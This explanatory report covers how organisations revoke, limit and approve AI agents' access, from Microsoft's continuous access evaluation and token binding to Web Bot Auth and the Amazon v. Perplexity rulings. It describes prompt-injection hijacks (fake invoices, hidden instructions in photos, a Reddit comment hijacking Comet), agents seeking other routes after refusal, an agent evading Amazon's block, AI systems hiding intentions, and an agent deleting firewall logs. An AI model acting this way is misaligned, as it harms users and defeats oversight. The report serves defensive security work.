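Suppose Mara's agent is reading files in SharePoint when an administrator revokes her sessions. Entra notifies SharePoint, which rejects the agent's next request even though the token has not expired. The rejection includes a "claim challenge", a message that sends the program back to Entra for a new token. Entra applies its rules again and prompts Mara to sign in. The agent in her browser can then continue.

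Services can also report back to Entra. If a request comes from an address outside the company's permitted range, a participating service can refuse it at once. This helps against a thief on another network, but not against an agent on Mara's laptop.

Microsoft's documentation lists Exchange Online, SharePoint Online, Teams and Microsoft Graph (an interface to many of its services) as supporting CAE. To find others, ERNW requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft services and checked each for the mark that shows CAE support. Of the 740 tokens it could read, 33 (about 4.5%) had the mark. These included tokens for Azure DevOps and Power BI, but not for Azure Resource Manager or Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets. Other companies cannot add CAE to their own services because Microsoft provides no public interface for it. They can get some of the benefit only if the customer routes traffic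 through Global Secure Access. Revoking Mara's sessions at Entra therefore may not end her session in another vendor's accounts system.

ERNW also measured how long a revoked token kept working, with three measurements for each event at each of the four main services. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected it within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Checks on network location took effect immediately every time. The sample is too small for precise averages, but the results fit Microsoft's warning of delays of up to 15 minutes.

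| Time until access ends | When this applies | Requests at one every two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10–40 seconds | Most events at SharePoint and Teams | 5–20 |
| 5 minutes | Slower events at Exchange | 150 |
| 15 minutes | Longest delay in Microsoft's warning | 450 |
| 1 hour | Ordinary token, with no early check | 1,800 |
| 28 hours | Longest CAE token, if no event occurs | 50,400 |

The last row reflects a trade-off: Microsoft lets CAE tokens remain valid for up to 28 hours because events, not expiry, are meant to end access when necessary. That reasoning fails for a hijacked agent that triggers no event. In ERNW's sample, only seven of the 33 services issued such long-lived tokens, and an administrator can prevent them by setting a sign-in frequency in conditional access.

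Continuous access evaluation (CAE) has several other gaps. A change to a policy or a user's group membership can take up to a day to reach the services, unless an administrator also revokes the user's sessions. Guest accounts, which companies often give to contractors, do not get the immediate checks. Turning on multifactor authentication counts as an event only through an older per-user setting, not through conditional access. CAE also depends on the program that requests the token, so a thief with a stolen refresh token that isn't tied to a device can request an ordinary access token, which CAE events do not cancel.

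### Shared Signals between companies

CAE is Microsoft's version of an open standard. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three specifications for sharing security events. The Shared Signals Framework delivers events between systems, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) describes changes to sessions, and RISC covers changes to account security.

Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight types of event:

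| Event | What the sender reports |
|---|---|
| Session revoked | A session has ended and the receiver should stop honouring it |
| Token claims change | A fact in a token, such as the user's role, is out of date |
| Credential change | Someone has added, changed or removed a password, passkey or similar credential |
| Assurance level change | The user has signed in by a stronger or weaker method than before |
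| Device compliance change | A device has begun or ceased to meet the company's requirements |
| Session established | A new session has begun |
| Session presented | The sender has seen a session in use |
| Risk level change | The risk for a user, device, session or other entity has become low, medium or high |

Mara's identity provider could use these events to signal an accounts system from another vendor to end her session within moments. Both companies have to support the standard and agree to exchange events, and the response is up to the accounts system.

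CAEP covers "human or robotic users", so its events can apply to an agent with its own identity. But CAEP has no event type for reporting that a web page has misled an agent. A company that detected this could send a risk level change or session revocation event, but detecting it would still be the hard part.

### Tying a credential to a key

Revocation would be less urgent if a stolen credential did not work for the thief. Engineers have therefore developed tokens that work only together with a secret key. For OAuth, the main method is DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define as follows:

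1. The agent's program creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. It signs its request for a token with the private key. The authorization server ties the token to the public key.
3. For each later request, the program signs a new proof. The proof contains the method and address of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks that the proof fits the request and that its key is the one tied to the token.

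Someone who copies only the token cannot produce the proof. But the signature does not cover the body of the request, so it does not protect the amount of a payment. Fett and colleagues also acknowledge that malicious code running inside the program can use the key without copying it. They consider this threat out of scope, since there is probably no feasible defence at that level. A hijacked agent presents the same problem without any malicious code, because its program signs the agent's request whether Mara or the attacker wanted it.

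Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) do a similar job for browser sessions. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how Chrome creates a key pair in the computer's security hardware, which keeps the private key from leaving the machine. The website issues short-lived session cookies, and Chrome must prove it has the private key to get a new one. Malware can still copy a cookie, but the copy soon stops working on other machines. Google reports a "significant reduction" in session theft for sessions protected by DBSC, but gives no figure.

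The technology reached Chrome on Windows in April 2026. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that it was on by default there for users of Google Workspace, the company's office software. Belfiore (2026), in *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session*, reported its extension to Macs in August. Each website must also add support. Report URI, a website-security service, did so for all logins in September. In *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, Helme (2026) believed it was among the first outside Google. Google is still working on a way to carry the protection through single sign-on, so that an application's session stays tied to the key that the identity provider used.

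DBSC does not restrict an agent in Mara's browser, because the browser has the key and renews the cookies whether she or the agent is using it. *Device Bound Session Credentials*, the W3C specification, says it does not aim to prevent this kind of misuse. It warns that the ability to sign will probably remain available to "any program running as the user on the user's device", which would include a local agent.

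### The Drift theft

The theft of Drift tokens in August 2025 shows how long it can take to withdraw access when one product connects to many organisations. Drift is a chat tool from Salesloft that businesses put on their websites. Customers had given it OAuth tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. Human thieves used the stolen tokens themselves, and Drift's AI chat agent did not misbehave, so the case is evidence about tokens rather than about how agents behave.

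Google's threat intelligence group said it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). The dates below come from three sources: Salesloft's statement, as reported by SecurityWeek; *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025); and an account by Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims.

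| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers have access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They later reach Drift's cloud systems and take customers' tokens |
| 8 August | Theft from customers' Salesforce accounts begins |
| 9 August | Attackers use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 12 August | Attackers enter Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | They export the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
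| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | Cloudflare learns that the theft affected it |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens, having found the affected users and revoked the tokens |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, blames the lack of coordinated revocation. Each organisation checked Drift's tokens on its own, and none had a shared way to learn that the tokens were compromised. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells products for this purpose, and the dates only partly support his argument. The Salesforce tokens were revoked for every customer at once, but this happened 12 days after the theft began and three days after Cloudflare's data was taken. Better signalling could have helped only after somebody detected the theft. The email tokens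 stayed valid for about eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working, and a shared warning might have closed that gap.

Even a revocation that took only five minutes to arrive would have come too late to stop the export once it had started. Tying the tokens to a key would have stopped the thieves only if Drift had kept its signing keys where the thieves could not reach or use them. Cloudflare recommends limiting the network addresses from which an integration may connect and giving each integration only the access it needs, and both measures work before anyone notices a theft.

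### What revocation can reach

Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text the attackers took, because customers had pasted them into support requests. Revoking Drift's access did not disable those tokens, so Cloudflare had to replace each one. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed. Applied to Mara's agent, their distinction looks like this:

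| State of the operation | Effect of revoking the agent's access | What else the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not yet read a file | It cannot read the file, once the service knows | Nothing more is necessary |
| The agent has read the file and kept a copy | The copy remains | Control how the agent uses the copy, or delete it |
| The agent has submitted a payment that is still pending | The payment may still go through | Ask the bank to cancel it |
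| The connection failed and nobody knows whether the payment went through | The agent cannot retry | Ask the bank what happened |
| The agent has emailed the file to an outsider | None | Replace any passwords or keys in the file and tell the people affected |

For actions that disclose information, a check beforehand is more useful than quick revocation, because a recipient cannot be made to forget a confidential document. A mistaken payment is different because a bank might reverse it.

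Access is also harder to withdraw when agents pass work to each other. A second agent may continue after the company has stopped the first, unless the company also revokes the access the first one delegated. But the second agent may also be working for other people, so cutting it off entirely may be wrong. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that follows the chain of permissions and keeps a shared agent's access while at least one independent authorisation remains.

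When the agent inherits Mara's browser session, the company can't withdraw the agent's access without also withdrawing hers. Ending the session stops the agent and signs Mara out, and the agent regains access when she signs back in unless she has turned it off.

### Permissions that shrink when conditions change

An organisation could also reduce an agent's permissions as soon as the reasons for trusting it weaken, before anything goes wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system called ACCA that does this. The user or organisation sets the maximum authority the agent can have. ACCA then uses evidence such as test results and reports on the state of the systems involved to work out how much of that authority is currently justified.

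A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if it is both valid and applicable to the current situation X_t:

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X_t)

In Shajari's example, a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade on its own. When markets become turbulent, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply. ACCA might then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each trade, or allow the agent only to make recommendations. The agent can regain its authority when suitable evidence is available again.

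ACCA numbers each state of the agent's authority, and calls the number an epoch, so that old approvals stop working after such a change. Suppose the agent gets permission for an order in epoch 41 and the order waits in a queue. Market conditions change, the agent's limit falls and the epoch becomes 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the enforcement point refuses it because it has the old number, and the agent has to ask again under the new limit. The check has to happen at the point where the order takes effect, because the authority could change again after an earlier check.

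Shajari tested ACCA on prepared trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The software denied actions by default, reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. These tests show that ACCA can follow its own rules in one field, but not how well it would choose the right level of authority in a real company, where someone has to decide which evidence matters and keep it up to date.

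Other systems score the risk of each action. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares several methods on AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o. Its proposed method missed 3.93% of risky cases and wrongly flagged 36.68% of harmless ones. Sentinel, a rival method, missed 4.96% and wrongly flagged 89.81%. Even at the lower false alarm rate, an agent taking 1,800 harmless actions in an hour would have about 660 of them flagged. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends using risk scores only to add checks to actions that fixed rules already allow. For example, a rule against sending personal data outside the company should apply whatever the score.

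### Asking the user

The usual further check is to ask the user for approval, as Chrome does before a purchase. This is the only check so far that takes into account what Mara wants. It works only if she reads the request, understands it and is willing to refuse.

NIST warns that frequent approval requests lead to consent fatigue, in which users approve by reflex to keep the work moving. It compares this with an attack on multifactor authentication in which thieves who have a password send the victim repeated login prompts until she accepts one to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can teach its user the same habit without any attacker. NIST is also concerned about requests for information, because an agent that can ask its user questions can ask for her password.

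Studies of software developers, who were early users of agents, support the warning. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Repeated approval may reflect tiredness rather than trust, which is a reason not to let an agent learn its permissions from the user's past approvals.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Weaknesses in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases where harm occurred,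 so they cannot show how often approval prevents it.

People can still pay attention to an agent after turning on automatic approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work. Watching can catch a mistake in code before anyone uses it, but it is a poor safeguard for a payment that takes effect in a second.

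*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer with limited attention, who is reliable for a certain number of reviews and then becomes less so, down to a fixed minimum. This decline is an assumption of the model, not a measurement. The model suggests that each unnecessary prompt uses up attention the reviewer may need for a later, dangerous one.

### Asking less often, about more important things

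One remedy is a sandbox, which avoids many approval prompts by confining the agent to certain files and network addresses and letting it work freely within those limits. This would help less with Mara's agent, because its most dangerous actions take place in online accounts, not on her computer.

The user can also approve a plan once instead of each step. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a promising approach. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks the user to approve its plan and asks again when it submits the finished code. Mara could approve a plan to read three named invoices and create three drafts. Zhou and Zhang suggest that one approval should cover all the calls that carry out the same decision, and that the agent should ask again only when it needs something beyond what was approved. Progent similarly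 asks only when a policy expands. Approving a plan protects Mara only if software enforces it. Otherwise, a malicious invoice could change what the agent does after she approves.

For rare and costly actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, a company can require a passkey. An agent that controls the browser might click an ordinary "Allow" button by itself, but a passkey needs a gesture from a person. The approval should also apply only to the exact action on the screen, as it does in SUDP. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) sets out tests of whether the software that runs agents lets anyone change an action after the user has approved it, or lets a program use the same approval twice, for instance by returning the agent to an earlier state. The paper also notes that an agent can reach an approval step that runs in its own process. It is safer to have a separate program show the request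 and record the answer.

The wording of the request also matters, because Mara can judge "Change the bank account for supplier S-2041 to one ending 7730" more easily than a line of code. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo the action, which would help her decide which requests to check most carefully. It also notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If Mara stops her agent from changing the bank details in the accounts system, the company's rules need to block the same change through the supplier's portal or an email to a colleague.

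## Can a website recognise an agent on a customer's account and refuse it?

A website can recognise an agent reliably only if the agent identifies itself. The site can also guess from behaviour, but the agent's maker can respond by changing the software to look like an ordinary browser. A site may still refuse the agents it recognises and forbid agents in its terms of service. In the United States, an appeals court ruled against Amazon in August 2026, so anti-hacking law now offers sites little help against the maker of an agent that runs in the customer's own browser.

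Suppose Mara, at home, asks her agent to reorder printer paper. The shop does not manage her laptop, did not choose her browser and may never have dealt with the agent's maker. It receives her session cookie from her usual IP address, so the visit looks like a normal login. Her bank is in much the same position, although it can ask her to approve a payment. A delegated token would identify the agent, but only if the shop accepts such tokens and the agent's maker uses them.

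### Behaviour and declared names

A website can sometimes recognise an agent by its behaviour. An agent may complete a long form in a second, click the exact centre of every button or load pages at regular intervals. Sites also look for traces of automation software. None of these signs is proof, because password managers also fill in forms instantly and some people with disabilities control a browser in unusual ways. A strict rule therefore turns away real customers. Developers can also add pauses to make an agent harder to detect.

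A website's block on an agent may not last long. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Amazon detected the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser in its store in early August 2025 and introduced a measure to restrict it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around the measure. This is only Amazon's account, and the letter doesn't explain how Amazon detected the agent.

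The user agent string names the browser, but any program can change it, so an agent's name in the string is weak evidence that the request came from that agent. The string can also mislead when nobody is hiding an agent. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post by a former Mozilla engineer, points out that Chrome's own string contains the names Mozilla and Safari, because websites often withhold features from browsers they do not recognise. Vivaldi, another browser, mostly sends Chrome's string for the same reason. A string that reads "Chrome" is therefore weak evidence of deception.

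### One signed request

Web Bot Auth replaces the declared name with a signature that other programs cannot copy. It applies HTTP Message Signatures, a published standard (RFC 9421) for signing chosen parts of a web request. A signed request from Mara's agent might look like this, with the long values cut short:

```http
GET /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
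Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796115600;expires=1796115660;
  keyid="k7Qz...";nonce="p4Xr...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mB0f...:
```

1. The agent's vendor has created a pair of keys and published the public one at a standard address on its own domain, agent.example.
2. The vendor's software puts together a short text from the shop's host name, the vendor's address and the values in `Signature-Input`. It signs this text with the private key.
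3. The shop reads `Signature-Agent`, fetches the vendor's public keys and picks the one that matches `keyid`.
4. It checks that the 60 seconds between `created` and `expires` have not run out, and that it has not already seen the random value in `nonce`.
5. It rebuilds the same text from the request and verifies the signature.
6. If the signature is valid, the shop applies its own rule for this vendor. It might let the agent read past orders but not place new ones.

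The signature proves that someone with the vendor's private key signed a request for this shop within the last minute. The cookie identifies Mara and the signature identifies the vendor, but nothing in the request shows that she asked this vendor's agent to act. The signature also doesn't cover the page address or the body, so it would not reveal a change from one pack of paper to 50. RFC 9421 lets a signer cover those parts, which would let the shop detect changes made in transit. It would not show the order's purpose, though, and a hijacked agent's requests would carry equally valid signatures.

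A vendor that runs browsers on its own servers can keep the private key for signing requests there. If the vendor put the same key in every copy of a browser that customers install, someone could extract the key and sign requests as the vendor. An agent that runs on a customer's device therefore needs either a separate key for each device or a server that signs each request for it.

A site cannot use a missing Web Bot Auth signature to tell an agent from a person, because people's browsers do not sign requests either. A vendor that expects its agent to be refused therefore has a reason not to sign. Web Bot Auth helps a site admit agents whose vendors want them recognised, but does little to keep out the rest.

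### Adoption and FIDO's work

Web Bot Auth started as a draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, and the IETF set up a working group for it in 2025. OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent this way. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, checks the signatures and lets site owners write rules for signed agents. Amazon's cloud business added signing to the browser it rents to agent developers. In October 2025, the card network Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth and labels whether an agent is browsing or paying. The agent supplies that label itself, so the merchant still has to decide whether to believe it. Support in these products does not show how much agent traffic is signed.

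The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is working on ways to show that a customer consented to what an agent does. In April 2026, it announced a working group on authentication for agents, along with work on payments that starts from contributions by Google and Mastercard. Both use signed records of what the customer authorised, which a merchant could compare with an order. The announcement did not include a finished standard.

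### Amazon v. Perplexity: the claims

Amazon first objected to Perplexity's shopping features in November 2024. Perplexity was then placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, which could make returns difficult. According to Kaba's letter, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies reached an agreement. Comet's agent, the Assistant, works in the customer's own account instead.

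Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Educated Guesswork quotes the central passages of the complaint. Amazon alleged that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised its agent as a person using Chrome. It argued that sites can't protect customers unless agents identify themselves, and cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data. It also said the agent degraded the personalised shopping experience.

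Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it wrote that Comet stores login details only on the user's device. In its appeal brief, described by PPC Land (2026), Perplexity argued that a person who visits Amazon with Comet does not give Perplexity access to Amazon, just as a person who visits with Safari does not give Apple access. It added that Edge, Brave and Opera send much the same user agent string as Comet, and that the Assistant needs further manual approval from the user before it buys anything. Perplexity attributed Amazon's objection to advertising, since an agent can skip sponsored products. Amazon's advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

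### The rulings

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Federal district court in San Francisco | Bars Comet's agent from Amazon's protected systems while the case continues |
| By 17 March | Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court) | Pauses that order during the appeal |
| 4 August | Ninth Circuit | Cancels the order and returns the case to the district court |
| 10 September | Ninth Circuit | Leaves the August ruling in place after a further request from Amazon |

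Judge Maxine Chesney, who issued the March order, held that a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's. She relied heavily on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company was liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. PPC Land reports that she said at the hearing that "people ought to be allowed to bring these kinds of shopping assistants in" but felt "kind of stuck" with such a broad law. The order never took practical effect because the appeals court paused it on the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

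The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the browser contacts Amazon. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), filed for the digital rights group, the browser maker Mozilla and others, describes this design. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might instead be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity uses to go in itself, according to a Stockopedia news report. Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity, so the user cannot be the only one with access.

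The three judges sided with Perplexity on this point. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They saw the Assistant as a tool that helps the user access Amazon. The Californian claim failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminally liable for using an agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes their view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

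The ruling is narrow. The court said that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses the role of the product's design. A court might rule differently on an agent in a remote browser, where the vendor's servers contact the shop directly. Educated Guesswork doubts that this distinction between local and remote browsers makes much technical sense, because a vendor could move the model onto the customer's laptop without changing what the agent does. A vendor could also send commands to the customer's browser that she never asked for, and the traffic would still come from her machine.

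### The position in December 2026

Amazon has turned to contract law. In a footnote, the appeals court confirmed that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling depends on how those servers work, so the accusation could matter if Amazon can prove it.

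An earlier case shows that contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. According to Ropes & Gray, hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn, won an important CFAA ruling in 2022. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Contract claims are harder for Amazon because, according to Perplexity's brief, Amazon has acknowledged that only its users are party to its Conditions of Use.

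Amazon can also block agents without a court order. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" had broken Amazon's terms. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent uses stored login details without seeing them. The block shows that Amazon could recognise at least some of Muse's visits without the agent declaring its name.

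No injunction from this case currently appears to bar Comet from Amazon, and the dispute is back before the district court. Customers who use an agent on Amazon may still be breaking its terms.

### The customer's choice and the site's duty

A customer can argue that she is entitled to choose her own software and help. People already use screen readers, translation tools and ad blockers whether or not a site's owner approves. Educated Guesswork warns that if a shop's terms could dictate which agent a customer uses, the same reasoning would let the shop ban ad blockers and sue the browser makers that include them. A shop also has reasons to dislike an agent that helps its customers well. An agent that ignores sponsored results and looks for the lowest price may serve Mara better than the page Amazon designed. McSherry and colleagues argue that a criminal law against break-ins is a poor way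 to settle this conflict because it would give large companies a veto over competing tools.

Even without advertising, a shop would have a case for refusing agents, because it stores customers' addresses and payment details and has to deal with the fraud when someone misuses them. An agent that reads a shop's pages also reads text from strangers. On a booking site, for example, a hotel owner could hide an instruction in a photograph that leads the agent to choose that hotel. The site is well placed to look for such content, and it can investigate better if it knows which orders came from agents. Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing, summarised by MLex (2026), that site owners are best placed to guard against agents' unintended actions. It also compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

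Amazon's security concern has a real basis, because Brave had shown that a Reddit comment could hijack Comet. There is less evidence of harm to Amazon's customers, and Perplexity says in its brief that Amazon produced no customer complaints about the Assistant. Amazon's position is also less consistent than its comparison suggests, because its own "Buy for Me" agent buys from other shops' websites. According to the same brief, it often does so without the shop's knowledge.

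Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's post, sees no easy answer. If every site could enforce such terms strictly, people could incur legal liability during ordinary browsing. Yet Amazon had made its wishes clear, and site owners need some power to refuse visitors in order to stop hostile ones. A duty to identify agents would partly serve both users and site owners if it came with limits on when a site may refuse agents, but without those limits it would mainly make blocking easier.

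Whether or not a shop can recognise an agent, it can require a passkey before anyone adds a delivery address or places a large order, and let customers use agents for everything else.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase?

None of the rulings in Amazon v. Perplexity decides who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment that the customer did not want. Under existing payment law, that depends on whether the customer authorised the payment, but the law was written without AI agents in mind.

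In the United States, Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers, treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and she gained nothing from it. If she gave that person her card or login details, the transfer does not count as unauthorised unless she had already told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. For credit cards, federal law limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50. Banks in the UK and the EU must normally refund a payment to which the customer did not consent, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

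If Mara's agent misreads her request and orders 12 boxes of paper instead of one, she will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy or her right to cancel, because she authorised the agent to buy and no other person was involved. The appeals court's view that the agent is her tool supports this conclusion, though that ruling concerns only access under hacking law.

An order that an attacker triggers through a hidden instruction is harder to classify. Mara could argue that the attacker started the payment without her authority. The bank could answer that the order came from a tool to which she had given her login. Regulation E does not clearly settle which is right, and its exception for shared login details is worded for details shared with a person.

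Contracts may leave the customer with the loss. Kaba claims in the letter that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security. That is an opponent's summary, but a customer should check what refunds an agent's maker promises before she lets the agent pay. If she disputes an order, a signed request would at least leave a record that an agent placed it.

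## Is zero trust enough, and what should organisations allow?

Zero trust alone does not make an agent safe. It can limit which accounts an agent reaches and what it does there, but an access check cannot confirm that an invoice is genuine or that a payment is what the user wanted. Specialists disagree about what to do next. Some want organisations to apply the identity standards they already have, and others want a further check on the purpose of each action. A third group would keep agents out of sensitive accounts.

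### Apply the existing standards

Fisher and Galluzzo argue for using existing standards in their August post for NIST. They see most problems with agents as old ones, such as shared passwords, keys that never expire and accounts with too much access. Established remedies include short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, tied to a key. They suggest that one of the most important steps is for an organisation to compare its identity practices with the standards, because agents will make any weakness worse.

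There is good evidence that organisations do not apply these standards, including surveys in which only a minority gave agents their own identities. The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between what people expect of identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies shows what this neglect could lead to. A customer support agent gets broad access at start-up, and the system stores that approval. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses the stored approval to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The obvious remedy is to check each request afresh, as zero trust already calls for.

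Fisher and Galluzzo call the standards a starting point and expect them to evolve. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises responses to a separate NIST request, finds agreement that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The OpenID Foundation's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025) concludes that current frameworks can handle simple uses of agents, but that highly autonomous agents raise unsolved questions about delegated authority.

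One commenter on the NIST post went further, arguing that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

### Judge the purpose of each action

Herbert, in *Agentic AI breaks zero trust*, describes an agent that reconciles invoices. It has valid credentials and passes every check, but it starts sub-agents, gathers sensitive data and leaves tokens unsecured. Herbert proposes "intent-based access control", which would validate an agent's goals, check the context and monitor the outcomes. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, similarly argues that the web's new identity standards for agents can help a site identify an agent but not decide whether to let it in.

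Herbert's example is weaker than it looks. Limits on delegation could have restrained the sub-agents, and ordinary token management would have secured the tokens. Only the gathering of sensitive data might require a judgement about purpose. Herbert also writes that current standards cannot capture delegation, but token exchange has an actor field for this. The article contains no test results, and Herbert works for Strata Identity, which sells identity software.

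In another scenario from the six agencies, a malicious insider asks an agent that updates software to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has broad write access, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. The system failed to check the insider's authority. If it had limited the agent to the insider's own rights, it would have refused the deletion without having to judge the insider's intent.

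Better permissions still leave a gap, because they would not stop a malicious email from leading Mara's agent to create a false bill.

### Can anything check intent reliably?

A system cannot observe a user's intent directly, so it has to compare an action with evidence of what the user wanted. That comparison is only as reliable as the evidence.

| What makes the check | What it compares or examines | Main weakness |
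|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | The action's details and an approved limit, such as a supplier and an amount | It covers only what the limit mentions |
| Data tracking, as in Fides and SPIDES | Whether untrusted content influenced the action | It needs correct labels and can block useful work |
| A second model | The action and the user's request | It makes mistakes in both directions |
| A monitor that relies on the agent's account of itself | The action and the purpose the agent gave | A misled agent may give a wrong purpose |
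| The user | The action and what she wanted | She may approve without reading |

The agent's own account of what it is doing is the weakest evidence. The agencies recommend flagging any mismatch between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour, but they also warn that some AI systems have hidden their intentions. An honest agent fooled by a fake invoice could also pass this check, because it would report that it is paying a supplier and its actions would match the report.

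A second model is more useful, especially if it receives the user's request but not the page that may contain the attack. Chrome's critic works this way, and the agencies recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run. Neither Google's nor Anthropic's published results show how well such a check works by itself.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than missed attacks. The method proposed in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* wrongly flagged 36.68% of harmless cases. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 10,000 actions, the method would catch nearly all of the 10 harmful ones but also flag about 3,660 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 380 would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The method scores risk, not intent, but the same arithmetic applies to any check that flags actions.

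Even a perfect check of the agent's actions against the user's request would miss some fraud. If Mara asks her agent to enter this week's invoices and one of them is fake, entering it matches her request. An ordinary rule could expose the fraud by comparing the invoice with a purchase order or the supplier's existing bank details, provided the attacker can't change those records.

Intent is therefore easiest to check when someone can express it as limits on the recipient, the amount or the record. A model's judgement is useful as an additional check that can stop an action or refer it to a person, but it should not permit anything the limits forbid.

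### Keep agents out of sensitive accounts

The argument for closing accounts to agents is that as long as text on a page can redirect them, an attacker may be able to use any permission they hold. Even if attacks rarely succeed, one success against payroll could be very expensive.

The acceptable rate depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent saves £5 of staff time on each payment run, and a hijacked run would cost £50,000. Ignoring other costs, the agent is worth using only if attackers hijack fewer than one run in 10,000. If one run in 100 encounters an attack, that means fewer than 1% of attacks can be allowed to succeed. These figures are invented, but a company could put in its own.

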